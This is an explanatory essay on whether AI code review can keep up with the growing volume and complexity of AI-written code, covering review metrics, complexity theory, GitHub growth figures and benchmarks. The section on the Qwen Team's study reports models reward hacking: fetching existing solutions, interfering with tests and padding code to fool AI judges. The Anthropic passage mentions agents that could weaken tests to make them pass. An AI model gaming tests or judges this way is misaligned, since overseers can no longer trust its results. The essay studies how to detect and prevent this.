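# Whether AI code checking keeps pace with the complexity of AI-written code

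## What it would mean for code checking to keep pace

Code checking is the work of finding and fixing faults in a program before they do harm. For most of the history of software, people did it by reading one another's code, running tests and fixing problems that users reported. Language models now write a large share of new code, and they also check code for faults and security holes and repair it. Many of them work as coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that developers now spend more time reviewing code than writing it, and that human review is falling behind the agents' output. Whether AI checking can cover what human reviewers can't keep up with depends on how much code there is, how many faults it has and how hard those faults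 are to detect.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop decides to charge $5 for delivery, nothing on orders of $50 or more, and a further $15 on any parcel going abroad. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* (SDLC is short for software development lifecycle) describes how an agent might handle such a request. An employee explains what is needed in ordinary words. Claude, Anthropic's model, turns this into a specification (a statement of what the program must do), and then into a plan that names the files to change and the tests that should prove the change works. People correct and approve both documents before Claude writes any code. The guide is advice from a company that sells the agent, so it isn't evidence of how many companies work this way.

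For the shop, the result might be five lines of the programming language Python:

```
def delivery_fee(total, abroad):
    fee = 5
    if total >= 50: fee = 0
    if abroad: fee = fee + 15
    return fee
```

The agent tests the code as it goes. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a sixty-dollar domestic order should give a fee of zero. For bug fixes, Anthropic advises teams to have the agent write a test that fails because of the bug, and then to block the agent from editing that test. Otherwise, an agent told to make the tests pass could do so by weakening them.

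Next the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes. The team reviews the changes and, if it accepts them, merges them into the main codebase. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, shows the discussion, the results of automatic checks and anything still blocking a merge. It also shows the diff, the lines that the pull request adds, removes or alters.

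Code review means reading and testing a proposed change to find problems before it is merged, and AI now regularly takes part. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents examine the diff and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem. The service then checks each suspected problem against how the code actually behaves, discards false positives, ranks the rest by severity, and comments on the relevant lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. OpenAI runs its own AI reviewer on every pull request inside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

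Projects differ in who decides whether to merge code. Anthropic's AI reviewer checks nearly all of the company's own pull requests, but a person approves them, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Amplifying, which tracks pull requests by AI agents on public GitHub, examined 268 that were merged in the summer of 2026, excluding the smallest personal projects. It found no human reviewer on 54.5% of them, though the sample is small. The extreme case is called a "lights-off" software factory, where AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.

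The merged code reaches customers when it is released. In Anthropic's guide, the agent may prepare a release, but a named manager must authorise it. Afterwards, a script with no AI in it monitors a measure such as the rate of server errors. If the measure moves moderately outside its normal range, Claude looks for the cause. If it moves far outside, Claude may propose a fix as a new pull request or trigger a procedure that people approved in advance, such as returning to the previous version.

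### What a checker finds and what it misses

A defect, or bug, is a fault that makes a program behave differently than its makers intended. If the agent had typed `>` instead of `>=`, a customer spending exactly fifty dollars would pay for delivery that should be free. A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use to cause harm. If the value of `abroad` comes straight from the customer's web browser, an overseas customer with some technical skill can change it and avoid the surcharge.

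A checker's recall is the share of existing defects that it finds. Its precision is the share of its reports that identify real defects; the rest are false alarms. Suppose a batch of changes contains 20 defects and a reviewer files 15 reports, 10 of which identify different real defects. Recall is 10/20, or 0.5, and precision is 10/15, or about 0.67. A missed defect that also gets past every other check and reaches the merged or released code is an escaped defect.

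Precision is fairly easy to measure, because people can check each report. Recall is harder, because it requires a count of all the defects, including any that nobody has found yet. Watson and McCabe (1996), in *Structured Testing*, a manual for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that testing that finds no errors could mean good software or poor testing. Researchers work around this by starting from confirmed defects. Yang and colleagues traced such bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them and gave those pull requests to AI reviewers. They measured recall@k, the share of cases in which the known bug appears among the reviewer's top k findings. The best reviewer's recall@5 was 71.9%. This test leaves out bugs that people never noticed, so its recall may differ from recall on all the defects in the code.

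Recall and precision also pull against each other. Trębacz and colleagues want their reviewer to post the findings that maximise this quantity:

value of a finding = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In an invented example, a real finding saves 60 minutes, investigating any finding takes 10, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another 15. A finding with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 48 − 10 − 3 = 35 minutes, while one with a 20% chance is worth 12 − 10 − 12 = −10 minutes. The break-even chance is one in three, so a reviewer following this rule does not report anything less likely than that, including some real defects. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall on these grounds, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool. That seems right for a product people can choose not to use, though it means that a commercial reviewer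 may report fewer defects than the underlying model could find.

### What makes code complex

The crudest measure of complexity is size. A longer diff gives a reviewer more to read, but Watson and McCabe object that line counts depend heavily on the programming language and the code's layout.

They prefer cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code. MathWorks' *Cyclomatic Complexity* calculates it as the number of decision points plus one. Each `if`, `for` or `while` is a decision point, where the program can go one of two ways. The delivery function has two `if` statements, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3. The formal definition gives the same answer. It treats each statement in the body of the function as a point and each possible step from one statement to the next as an arrow. The complexity is the number of arrows minus the number of points plus two,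 here 7 − 6 + 2.

An order can take four routes, because it can be small or large and can go abroad or stay at home. Only three are "independent", meaning that the fourth route can be built by adding and subtracting the steps of the other three, so Watson and McCabe ask for three tests. A function with ten such `if` statements in a row has a cyclomatic complexity of 11 but 1,024 possible routes, so eleven well-chosen tests can exercise every decision and still leave most combinations untried. MathWorks recommends a cyclomatic complexity of at most 10 per function. Watson and McCabe write that, other things being equal, more complex functions are more likely to contain errors, and that the likelihood rises sharply past a certain point.

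Neither measure captures dependence on distant code. If another file stores order totals in cents, the condition `total >= 50` is true of a fifty-cent order, and nearly every customer gets the five-dollar charge waived. The diff looks fine and the cyclomatic complexity is still 3. This is a non-local bug, a defect that a reviewer can recognise only by looking at code or behaviour outside the diff. Such bugs are common. Yang and colleagues judged that the diff alone was enough to reveal 46.1% of the bugs in their sample of public projects, and only 22.8% of those in two very large company codebases.

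### A simple model of escaped defects

Volume, fault rate and checking ability fit into one line of arithmetic:

escaped defects = changes × defects per change × (1 − recall)

Recall here belongs to the whole chain of checks, from the first test to the last human reader. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Changes | Defects per change | Recall | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 |
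| Twice the changes, better checking | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 100 |
| The same, with more defects per change | 2,000 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 150 |

Doubling the changes cancels the whole gain from lifting recall from 0.5 to 0.75. If each change also contains 50% more defects, 150 escape, and recall would have to reach about 0.83 to bring the number back to 100. To keep the number of escaped defects constant, the share that the checks miss has to halve each time the total number of defects doubles. Starting from a recall of 0.5, a tenfold increase in changes requires a recall of 0.95. Recall cannot exceed 1, while the volume of code can grow with no obvious limit. If AI wrote code with half as many defects, that would also offset a doubling of output, even without better checking.

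Adding a checker raises recall only to the extent that it catches defects the others miss. Two checks that each find half the defects will together find three quarters if their misses are unrelated, but only half if they miss the same ones. A code-writing model and its reviewer could plausibly miss the same defects at OpenAI, where both were the same underlying model as of late 2025.

The formula ignores how serious each defect is. It counts a misspelt label and a hole in the payment system as one defect each, so the total can fall while the expected damage rises. It also leaves out false alarms, which take attention away from real defects, and the time needed to deal with a report. Someone has to triage the report (decide whether the defect is real, how serious it is and who should fix it), then write a fix and get it to users.

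The omission most likely to mislead is that recall may fall as code grows more complex. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on larger and more mixed diffs and on bugs that the diff does not reveal. Suppose a reviewer catches 75% of the defects in simple changes and 40% of those in complex ones. If complex changes account for a fifth of all defects, its overall recall is 68%. If they come to account for three fifths, recall drops to 54% even though the reviewer has not changed, and a benchmark with fixed test cases would miss the decline.

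### Three meanings of keeping pace

People who say that checking is keeping pace, or failing to, can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that checkers find a larger share of the defects, which is what most tests of AI reviewers measure. This share describes the checker's skill on a given kind of code. They may instead mean that fewer defects get through in total, which matters more to anyone who depends on the software. In the last row of the table, the share found has risen by half, and the average number of escaped defects per change has fallen from 0.1 to 0.075. But the total number reaching users has risen from 100 to 150. A vendor of review tools could correctly conclude from these figures that checking has kept pace, while a hospital running the software could correctly conclude that it has not.

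Or they may mean that people and machines find and fix defects in time. An ordinary bug might need fixing before release, and a vulnerability needs fixing before an attacker exploits it. Excellent recall does not guarantee this, because recall counts defects that have been found but not yet fixed. If an AI search produces 100 valid reports a week and the maintainers can triage and fix 60, then after ten weeks 400 reports are waiting, and a new one added to the back of the queue waits nearly seven weeks.

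### AI systems that build their successors

Checking matters more for code that helps build the next AI system. A defect that escapes into the programs that train or monitor a new model could distort that model or hide a fault in it, and the new model may then write and check code itself. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted in August that AI was not yet building its successors with minimal human guidance, and that people still chose the research goals. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. If defects grew in proportion to the code, checks that once caught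 half of them would now need to catch about 94% to keep the number of escapes level.

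## Theoretical arguments about whether checking is easier than writing

How hard it would be to raise recall from 50% to 94% depends partly on whether checking a program is easier than writing it. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how hard it is to produce a correct solution and how hard it is to check one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes between gaps in recalling facts, in solving problems that take computation, and in matters of taste, such as recognising great prose without being able to write it. Code falls mainly under computation.

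In their own experiments, the researchers taught invented facts to four families of open models, each in two sizes, and found that the models could recognise a fact as true before they could state it. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated the new one but still accepted the old one. The experiments did not include code, but an AI reviewer with the same weakness might approve both outdated and current ways of using a software library.

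### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

Checking a finished Sudoku grid means confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains nine different digits, while filling one in can take many false starts. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses the puzzle to explain P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly find a solution whenever it can quickly check one. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no and some problems are far harder to solve than to check, but nobody had published a proof by late November 2026. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related conjecture about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Theorists had seen it as a warm-up for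 P versus NP since the late 1970s, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

Complexity theory results describe the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, so they may have little bearing on programs of realistic size. Take a logical formula with *n* true-or-false variables. Trying every setting to see whether any makes the formula true takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the conjecture that the worst-case time for this task must grow exponentially. OpenAI disproved the conjecture in October 2026. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm from the disproof still tries every setting on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

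The gap can also narrow in practice while the theory stays the same. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 blog post, distinguishes the formal problem from the looser idea that anything easy to check is easy to find. In the looser sense, AI and other advances in computing have already delivered most of the benefits hoped for from P = NP. If AI makes solutions easier to find but not easier to check, checking has less of an advantage over finding.

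### One failing input is enough to reject a program

A program is correct only if it works on every input, so one failing input proves it incorrect. Anyone can expose the mistyped `>` in the delivery function by trying a fifty-dollar order, even if they don't understand the rest of the code and couldn't write it themselves.

AI models seem to spot some faults that they fail to avoid when writing code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 pieces of AI-written code that a logic solver called Z3 had proved vulnerable, and asked the model that had written each one to review its security. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. This is limited evidence against the idea that models can no longer check what they write. All the code was vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. The researchers also chose only cases where the model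 had failed to write secure code, so the test doesn't measure how much easier reviewing is than writing across ordinary code.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A non-trivial property is one that some programs have and others lack, such as charging the correct delivery fee on every order.

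Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program calculates delivery fees correctly. For any program X, one could write a new program that runs X, ignores the result, and then calculates the fee correctly. The new program is correct if X finishes and incorrect if X runs forever, because it then never produces a fee. The checker's result would therefore show whether X ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

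Useful checkers are still possible. A tool can judge most programs correctly and return "don't know" for the rest. It can also reject some correct programs so that it never accepts an incorrect one. Writers can help by keeping code simple. The delivery function has no loops and only four paths, so a tool can check them all. A team could also refuse any code that its tools cannot verify.

Rice's theorem also makes for an uneven comparison between checking and writing, because the checker it rules out would have to judge every possible program, including deliberately confusing ones, while a writer needs to produce only one correct program. The theorem applied equally when people wrote all the code, so it can't by itself explain why checking would start to fall behind now.

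### Showing that no bug exists

One failing input is enough to show that a program has a bug, but showing that it has none requires ruling out failure on every input. Sudoku is a poor comparison for this second task because its 27 checks cover everything the grid must satisfy, whereas a program that has passed 27 tests may still fail on another input.

Bug reports are more like Sudoku solutions than programs are. A report that includes a failing input may have taken weeks of searching, but someone else can confirm it by running the program once on that input. The intuition behind P versus NP, that checking a solution can be easier than finding one, is therefore much more encouraging for people who triage such reports than for people who search for the bugs.

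A blind search can take a long time to find the bug in the delivery function. The mistyped `>` gives the wrong fee on only one of the 10,000 possible order totals from $0.00 to $99.99, so a thousand tests with random totals have about a 10% chance of including that total. A reviewer who thinks to test the boundary finds the bug immediately, so a good checker can need far fewer tests than a blind search.

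Passing tests does provide some assurance. If 3,000 orders drawn at random from real use all produce the right fee, the failure rate is probably below one in a thousand (with 95% confidence). A shop with a million orders could still overcharge up to a thousand customers a month. The estimate also doesn't apply to attackers, because they can deliberately choose an input that fails.

Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, describes testing as one-sided evidence, because a wrong program eventually fails a test but no number of passed tests confirms that a program is right. Zhao puts type checking, which checks that each part of a program receives the right kind of values, in a stronger category with formal proof checking, where a computer can immediately give a definite verdict. A machine-checked proof can cover every input, but *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that when AI can write proofs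 with little effort, the bottleneck becomes getting the specification right.

### Interactions between components

Two components that each work alone can still fail when combined. Among *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 45 pairs for 10 components and 4,950 for 100. If the work of checking grew in proportion to the number of pairs, a company that used AI to write 100 components instead of 10 would need 110 times as much checking. Checking groups of three or more would add further work.

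Programmers have long avoided most of this by dividing software into modules, which hide their inner workings and interact through narrow interfaces. If they split 100 components into ten modules of ten and treat each module as a single unit in its interactions with the others, there are 45 pairs of components inside each module and 45 pairs of modules, or 495 pairs in total. With 1,000 components, they can also group the modules in tens.

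| Components | All possible pairs | Pairs with nested groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 |

With this arrangement, the number of pairs grows roughly in proportion to the number of components. Types help with the connections that remain. Zhao notes that checks on types and interfaces can catch errors without examining the whole program. Zhao also notes that a sorting function does the same job in a web server as in a data pipeline. This is true only if the function has no side effects and shares no changing data with other code.

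Real software often breaks that condition. In the earlier mix-up of cents and dollars, both values are plain numbers, so an ordinary type checker would accept them. A programmer who thought of it could prevent the mistake by giving cents and dollars separate types. Yang and colleagues found that the diff alone revealed fewer than half of the bugs in their public projects, which suggests that many faults involve code outside the change. The pair count exaggerates the problem for well-divided code but may be more accurate for tangled code.

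### The Qwen Team's claim that the advantage has reversed

*The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that for coding agents, checking a solution is becoming harder than finding one, a reversal of the classical view. Models now reason better and their tools support longer work, so complicated candidate solutions are easy to generate, but the team thinks it is harder to tell reliably whether they are right.

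Its main reason is that nobody can directly measure what a user wants. Tests, scoring guides and AI judges are proxies for that intent. Users often can't state everything they expect until they see a result that gets something wrong. Training widens the gap between proxy and intent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the reward comes from passing tests, the model may learn to pass them without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

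The team judges a checking method by three qualities. Scalability is whether the method uses few enough resources to supply verdicts for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent it captures. Robustness is whether its verdicts stay reliable on varied inputs and against a model that is learning to exploit it. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but capture little of the user's intent. AI judges are scalable and more faithful than tests, but a stronger model can learn to fool them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them to scale.

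The main experiment used coding tasks that the team built from real GitHub pull requests. The team had already removed some known shortcuts, for example by deleting later versions of the code that might reveal the answer, but a model called Qwen-Turbo still found others, such as obtaining an existing solution or interfering with the tests. The team therefore added a monitor that examined the full record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. During training, an AI reviewer periodically checked recent attempts for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

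The table gives averages over three benchmarks. A solution that passed the tests counts as an exploited pass if the monitor detected a shortcut and as a clean pass if it didn't.

| Training | Exploited passes | Clean passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 28.57% | 40.22% | 68.79% |
| Tests and monitor | 0.56% | 60.53% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate, the sum of the other two, went down. Anyone looking only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated more and solved fewer tasks properly. In the run without the monitor, test results could stay high even as clean performance fell sharply late in training.

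The team used the same monitor to shape the training and to classify passes as clean. A model could have learned tricks that the monitor did not detect, which would have raised the clean rate. The fall from 28.57% to 0.56% therefore applies only to the shortcuts on the monitor's list, and the true rate of exploitation may be higher.

The other experiments relate more to faithfulness. When judges scored web pages from source code and screenshots, models learned to write needlessly long code to raise their scores. This was much less effective with a judge that observed the page in use. Another experiment used engineers' reactions to a coding assistant. A model trained with a method that explicitly used those reactions solved 28.1% of tasks on an internal benchmark, against 14.8% for one given plain training on the same kind of data.

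The hardest case was judging entire codebases that models had written from a description. AI judges compared up to four versions for each of 104 tasks, and the team used the original projects' tests as an approximate answer key. The best of the four judges, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the top version 70.4% of the time, and the weakest did so 54.5% of the time. A Qwen judge initially made errors such as reading the code without running it, repairing the code before grading it, and explaining away failed tests. Better instructions raised its accuracy from 57.9% to 67.4%, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 59.6%.

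### A general reversal or a problem with training rewards

To demonstrate a general reversal, researchers would need to show that a model with a given budget writes correct programs more reliably than it judges whether programs are correct, and that earlier models did not. The Qwen Team's experiments do not make that comparison. Picking the best of several codebases is a different task from writing one, so the 70.4% score for picking has no matching score for writing.

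The claim also departs from the classical view by comparing checking with producing a *candidate* solution rather than with finding a *correct* one. In some settings, candidates have always been easy to produce. Anyone can fill a Sudoku grid with random digits in a minute, but that doesn't make Sudoku easier to solve than to check. Producing correct code was still difficult for Qwen-Turbo, which failed to get a clean pass on about 39% of the tasks even after monitored training. Stronger models would write correct code more often, but stronger judges would also check it more accurately.

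The argument from intent has a similar weakness, because a vague request leaves both the checker and the writer unsure what the code should do. Vagueness does hurt checking more when the writer only has to produce something plausible and the checker has to spot where it departs from what the user wanted. Some AI-written pull requests fit this description, but a well-specified bug fix leaves much less room for such departures.

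The narrower claim about training is well supported. A model in training makes a huge number of attempts against the same reward, and any loophole that increases the reward becomes more common. A fixed check can therefore lose its value even if it worked well at first. Ordinary pull request review creates much less pressure to exploit loopholes, because the model that wrote the code usually isn't learning from that reviewer's verdict. Some pressure remains, since an agent that keeps revising its code until an AI reviewer approves it is also searching for something that will pass, and developers may have trained it against similar judges.

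The monitor is also evidence that checking can catch up. Once the team gave it the full record of each attempt and kept updating it, known exploitation almost vanished and clean performance rose by half. This fits the paper's recommendation that checkers and writers should improve together, and it is some evidence against the idea that checking has become harder than writing in general.

### What theory predicts and what needs measuring

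AI checkers should do best when they can demonstrate a failure, such as a crash on a particular input, and worst when correctness depends only on what someone intended the code to do. Testing alone cannot guarantee finding every bug in a program with too many inputs to try. A fixed check should become less useful if developers train models against it. The work of checking should grow roughly in proportion to the amount of code when components stay separate, and faster when they don't.

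None of these predictions gives a value for recall, the share of defects that a reviewer catches. AI reviewers could catch 60% or 95% of the defects in ordinary code without contradicting any theorem, and the figure could rise or fall as the code changes. The theory also doesn't predict how much computing power a review takes. OpenAI's measurements of review budgets matter because developers can review a program several times if each review takes a tenth of the computing power needed to write it. The interaction argument depends on how much code AI agents add and on whether they write it in well-separated modules or let dependencies spread.

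## How much code AI writes and how complex it is

Activity on GitHub more than doubled in the year to September 2026, a record year according to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that developers and agents made 34.3 billion commits (saved sets of changes), up from 12.9 billion the year before. Merged pull requests, which usually contain one or more commits each, reached 1.3 billion, up from 402 million two years earlier.

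Merged pull requests are the closest match in these figures to the "changes" in the formula for escaped defects. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported an average of 43.2 million merges a month, or about 518 million a year, up 23% on the year before. If GitHub still counts merges the same way, they then grew by about 150% in one year. With that growth, checks that used to catch half of all defects would need to catch 80% to keep the number of escaped defects constant, assuming defects per change stayed the same.

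Commits are harder to interpret. They grew about 2.7-fold on a like-for-like basis, but comparing the two reports' totals directly would suggest 34-fold growth, because the 2025 report counted nearly 1 billion commits. Even the 2.7-fold figure may overstate the growth in code, because an agent that saves its work after every small step makes more commits than a person who saves once a day.

### The share that agents start

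Coding agents started 17% of the pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. The September count was 110 million, about six times March's, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub saw activity pick up around June. It listed better models, better agent tools and more use of cloud computing as possible reasons, but didn't say how much each contributed.

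Those figures are enough for a rough estimate of all the pull requests opened in each month.

| | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Started by a detected agent | 18 million | 110 million |
| Agents' share | 17% | over 40% |
| All pull requests | 108 million | up to 275 million |
| No agent detected | 90 million | up to 165 million |

The last row may have grown by as much as 80% in six months, which is surprising because it should have shrunk if agents were simply replacing people. Some of that growth is probably undetected AI, since GitHub counts only agents that leave a recognisable trace and describes its figure as a minimum. A developer who copies code from a chatbot and submits it by hand would presumably count as human. The 40% is a share of first drafts and can't be read as a share of lines of code, because people may rewrite a draft before merging it and drafts differ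 greatly in size.

The annual totals don't show how fast commits were growing by the end. GitHub's engineers counted 7.38 billion commits in September, more than five times as many as a year earlier. That is over a fifth of the year's total, if they counted commits as the annual report did. *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub is now rebuilding its storage system to handle up to 35 times as many writes, so the company evidently doesn't expect growth to stop soon.

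Less information is available about the changes themselves. Rojas reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests alter more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. The gap is small, though reviewers of multi-file changes have to work out how the pieces fit together. If both percentages held all year, the rise in the agents' share of pull requests between March and September would have increased the proportion of multi-file pull requests across the platform only from about 80% to 82%. The number of multi-file pull requests would have grown about two and a half times over the same months, but nearly all of that growth would have come from the increase in pull requests overall.

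Repositories created during the year that contained an agent configuration file had eight times as many commits as those without one. GitHub warns that this is a correlation. People with a lot of code to write have more reason to set up an agent.

### Merged code at Anthropic

AI laboratories are further along. *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring* (Rojas, 2026), which draws on Anthropic's engineering blog, reports that Anthropic merged around 2,500 changes a day in May 2026, when Claude already wrote more than 80% of its merged code. By September it was merging more than 30,000 a day, a twelvefold increase in four months. On the same assumptions as before, a chain of checks that caught half of the defects in May would have needed to catch about 96% in September.

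That calculation probably overstates the need. A merge can be a one-line correction or a whole new service, so agents that work in small steps would raise the number of merges more than the amount of code. Smaller changes are also easier to check.

The surge overwhelmed Git, the standard software for recording versions of code, and a team of seven at Anthropic built a replacement in five months. According to Rojas, this moved the bottleneck to the builds and tests that each change must pass. Anthropic's automated tests fetch a copy of the code about 25 million times a day, or more than 800 times for each merged change, though some of those runs will have been repeats after a failure or for changes that nobody merged. Unlike human reading, automated testing can grow as computers are added. Anthropic also found that every bottleneck it removed immediately led to more code, and called the demand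 for merging "practically infinite". If that is right, faster checking alone will not let the checkers catch up, because some of the time saved will go into writing more code.

### How long a task models can complete

The number of code changes doesn't measure their complexity. The best-known measure of how hard a task AI can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it should complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert takes. To estimate the horizon, researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks and have the model attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer and find the task length at which it crosses 50%.

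In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, at around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, growing by a factor of a little over three each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the pace had since risen to a doubling about every 3.6 months, or a factor of ten each year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

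METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In early 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human times. No variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a consistent error as large as the normal spread between people. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

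AI also seems to handle shorter tasks in real work than in tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The companies didn't use METR's tasks, so the ratios reflect differences in both the work and how it was measured. Still, a gap that large is a reason not to assume that agents routinely merge 27 hours' worth of work at once.

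### Why a long task need not mean complex code

Time horizons measure how much human effort a task would have taken, including reading, experimenting and dead ends, but they do not measure the resulting code. A developer might spend two days finding out why a few customers pay the wrong delivery fee, then fix it by changing `>` to `>=`. An agent asked to support twelve delivery zones could add a dozen `if` statements to the fee function within a minute, raising its cyclomatic complexity from 3 to 15. A model that passes a task's tests with a tangled program gets the same credit as one that passes with a clean program.

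A 50% time horizon is the task length at which half of a model's attempts fail. As horizons grow, people will give AI longer tasks, and someone has to tell the failures from the successes. This is simple for METR's 27-hour tasks, which have checkable answers. Progress is less even on tasks without such answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The steepest growth is therefore in work that is easy to check, and the trend may not carry over to software whose purpose is harder to define.

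### Agents that extend their own code

The most direct evidence on the structure of AI-written code comes from *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark by Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026). Most coding benchmarks test a model on one complete task, but this one has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and must extend its own code without any record of the earlier conversation.

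In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files and simple text patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version has to rewrite much of it for the second version and again for the fifth. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal design, and it never sees the tests.

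The researchers ran 15 models, and none fully solved any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is strict because tests from earlier checkpoints carry forward, so one early mistake can make all the later checkpoints fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% without the carried-forward tests and 66.8% on the core tests alone, which cover only what the specification explicitly asks for. As the programs grew over the course of a problem, the pass rate on core tests across all models fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times.

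#### Measuring erosion

The benchmark tracks two kinds of decline in quality. The first, structural erosion, is the tendency to cram new logic into functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a "mass":

mass = CC × √SLOC

A function's mass is its cyclomatic complexity (CC) multiplied by the square root of its number of lines of source code (SLOC). The square root keeps length from outweighing complexity. The delivery function, with a complexity of 3 and five lines, has a mass of 3 × √5, or about 6.7. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

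Take an invented shop program with three functions.

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 12 | 100 | 120 |
| Stock | 10 | 36 | 60 |
| Receipts | 5 | 16 | 20 |

Only the checkout function is above the threshold, so erosion is 120/200, or 0.60. An agent then adds gift vouchers, which need four more decisions. If it puts them in the checkout function, adding 44 lines, that function's complexity rises to 16 and its mass to 16 × √144 = 192. Erosion becomes 192/272, or about 0.71. If it writes a separate 49-line function instead, the new function has a complexity of 5 and a mass of 35, and erosion falls to about 0.51. Both versions work the same for customers, but the first is harder to test because sixteen independent paths through one function are harder to work through than twelve in one and five in another.

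The threshold makes erosion unstable in small programs. One extra `if` in the stock function would raise its complexity from 10 to 11, so its whole mass would count and erosion would rise from 0.60 to about 0.90. Averaging over many programs smooths out these jumps, but a single score means little. Erosion is also a proportion, so a large program can have the same score as a small one even though it has a much larger amount of complicated code to check.

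The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Duplicates matter for checking because a bug in copied code has to be found and fixed in every copy.

#### Decline over time and comparison with human projects

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 human open-source Python projects. The agents' code was 2.0 times more eroded and 2.3 times more verbose, and it got worse more often and by more. Per step, its erosion grew 5.0 times as fast and its verbosity 6.6 times as fast.

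The verbosity comparison seems biased against the agents. The researchers based some of their 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so habits peculiar to people were less likely to be included. Erosion doesn't have this problem because its formula is the same whoever wrote the code. Growth rates are a rougher comparison than levels, because each checkpoint requires a substantial new feature, while steps in a real project's history may be much smaller. The open-source projects may also have benefited from reviewers who sent untidy code back, whereas nobody reviewed the agents' work between checkpoints. The benchmark therefore shows what agents produce without review, and a team that reviews for structure could get better code.

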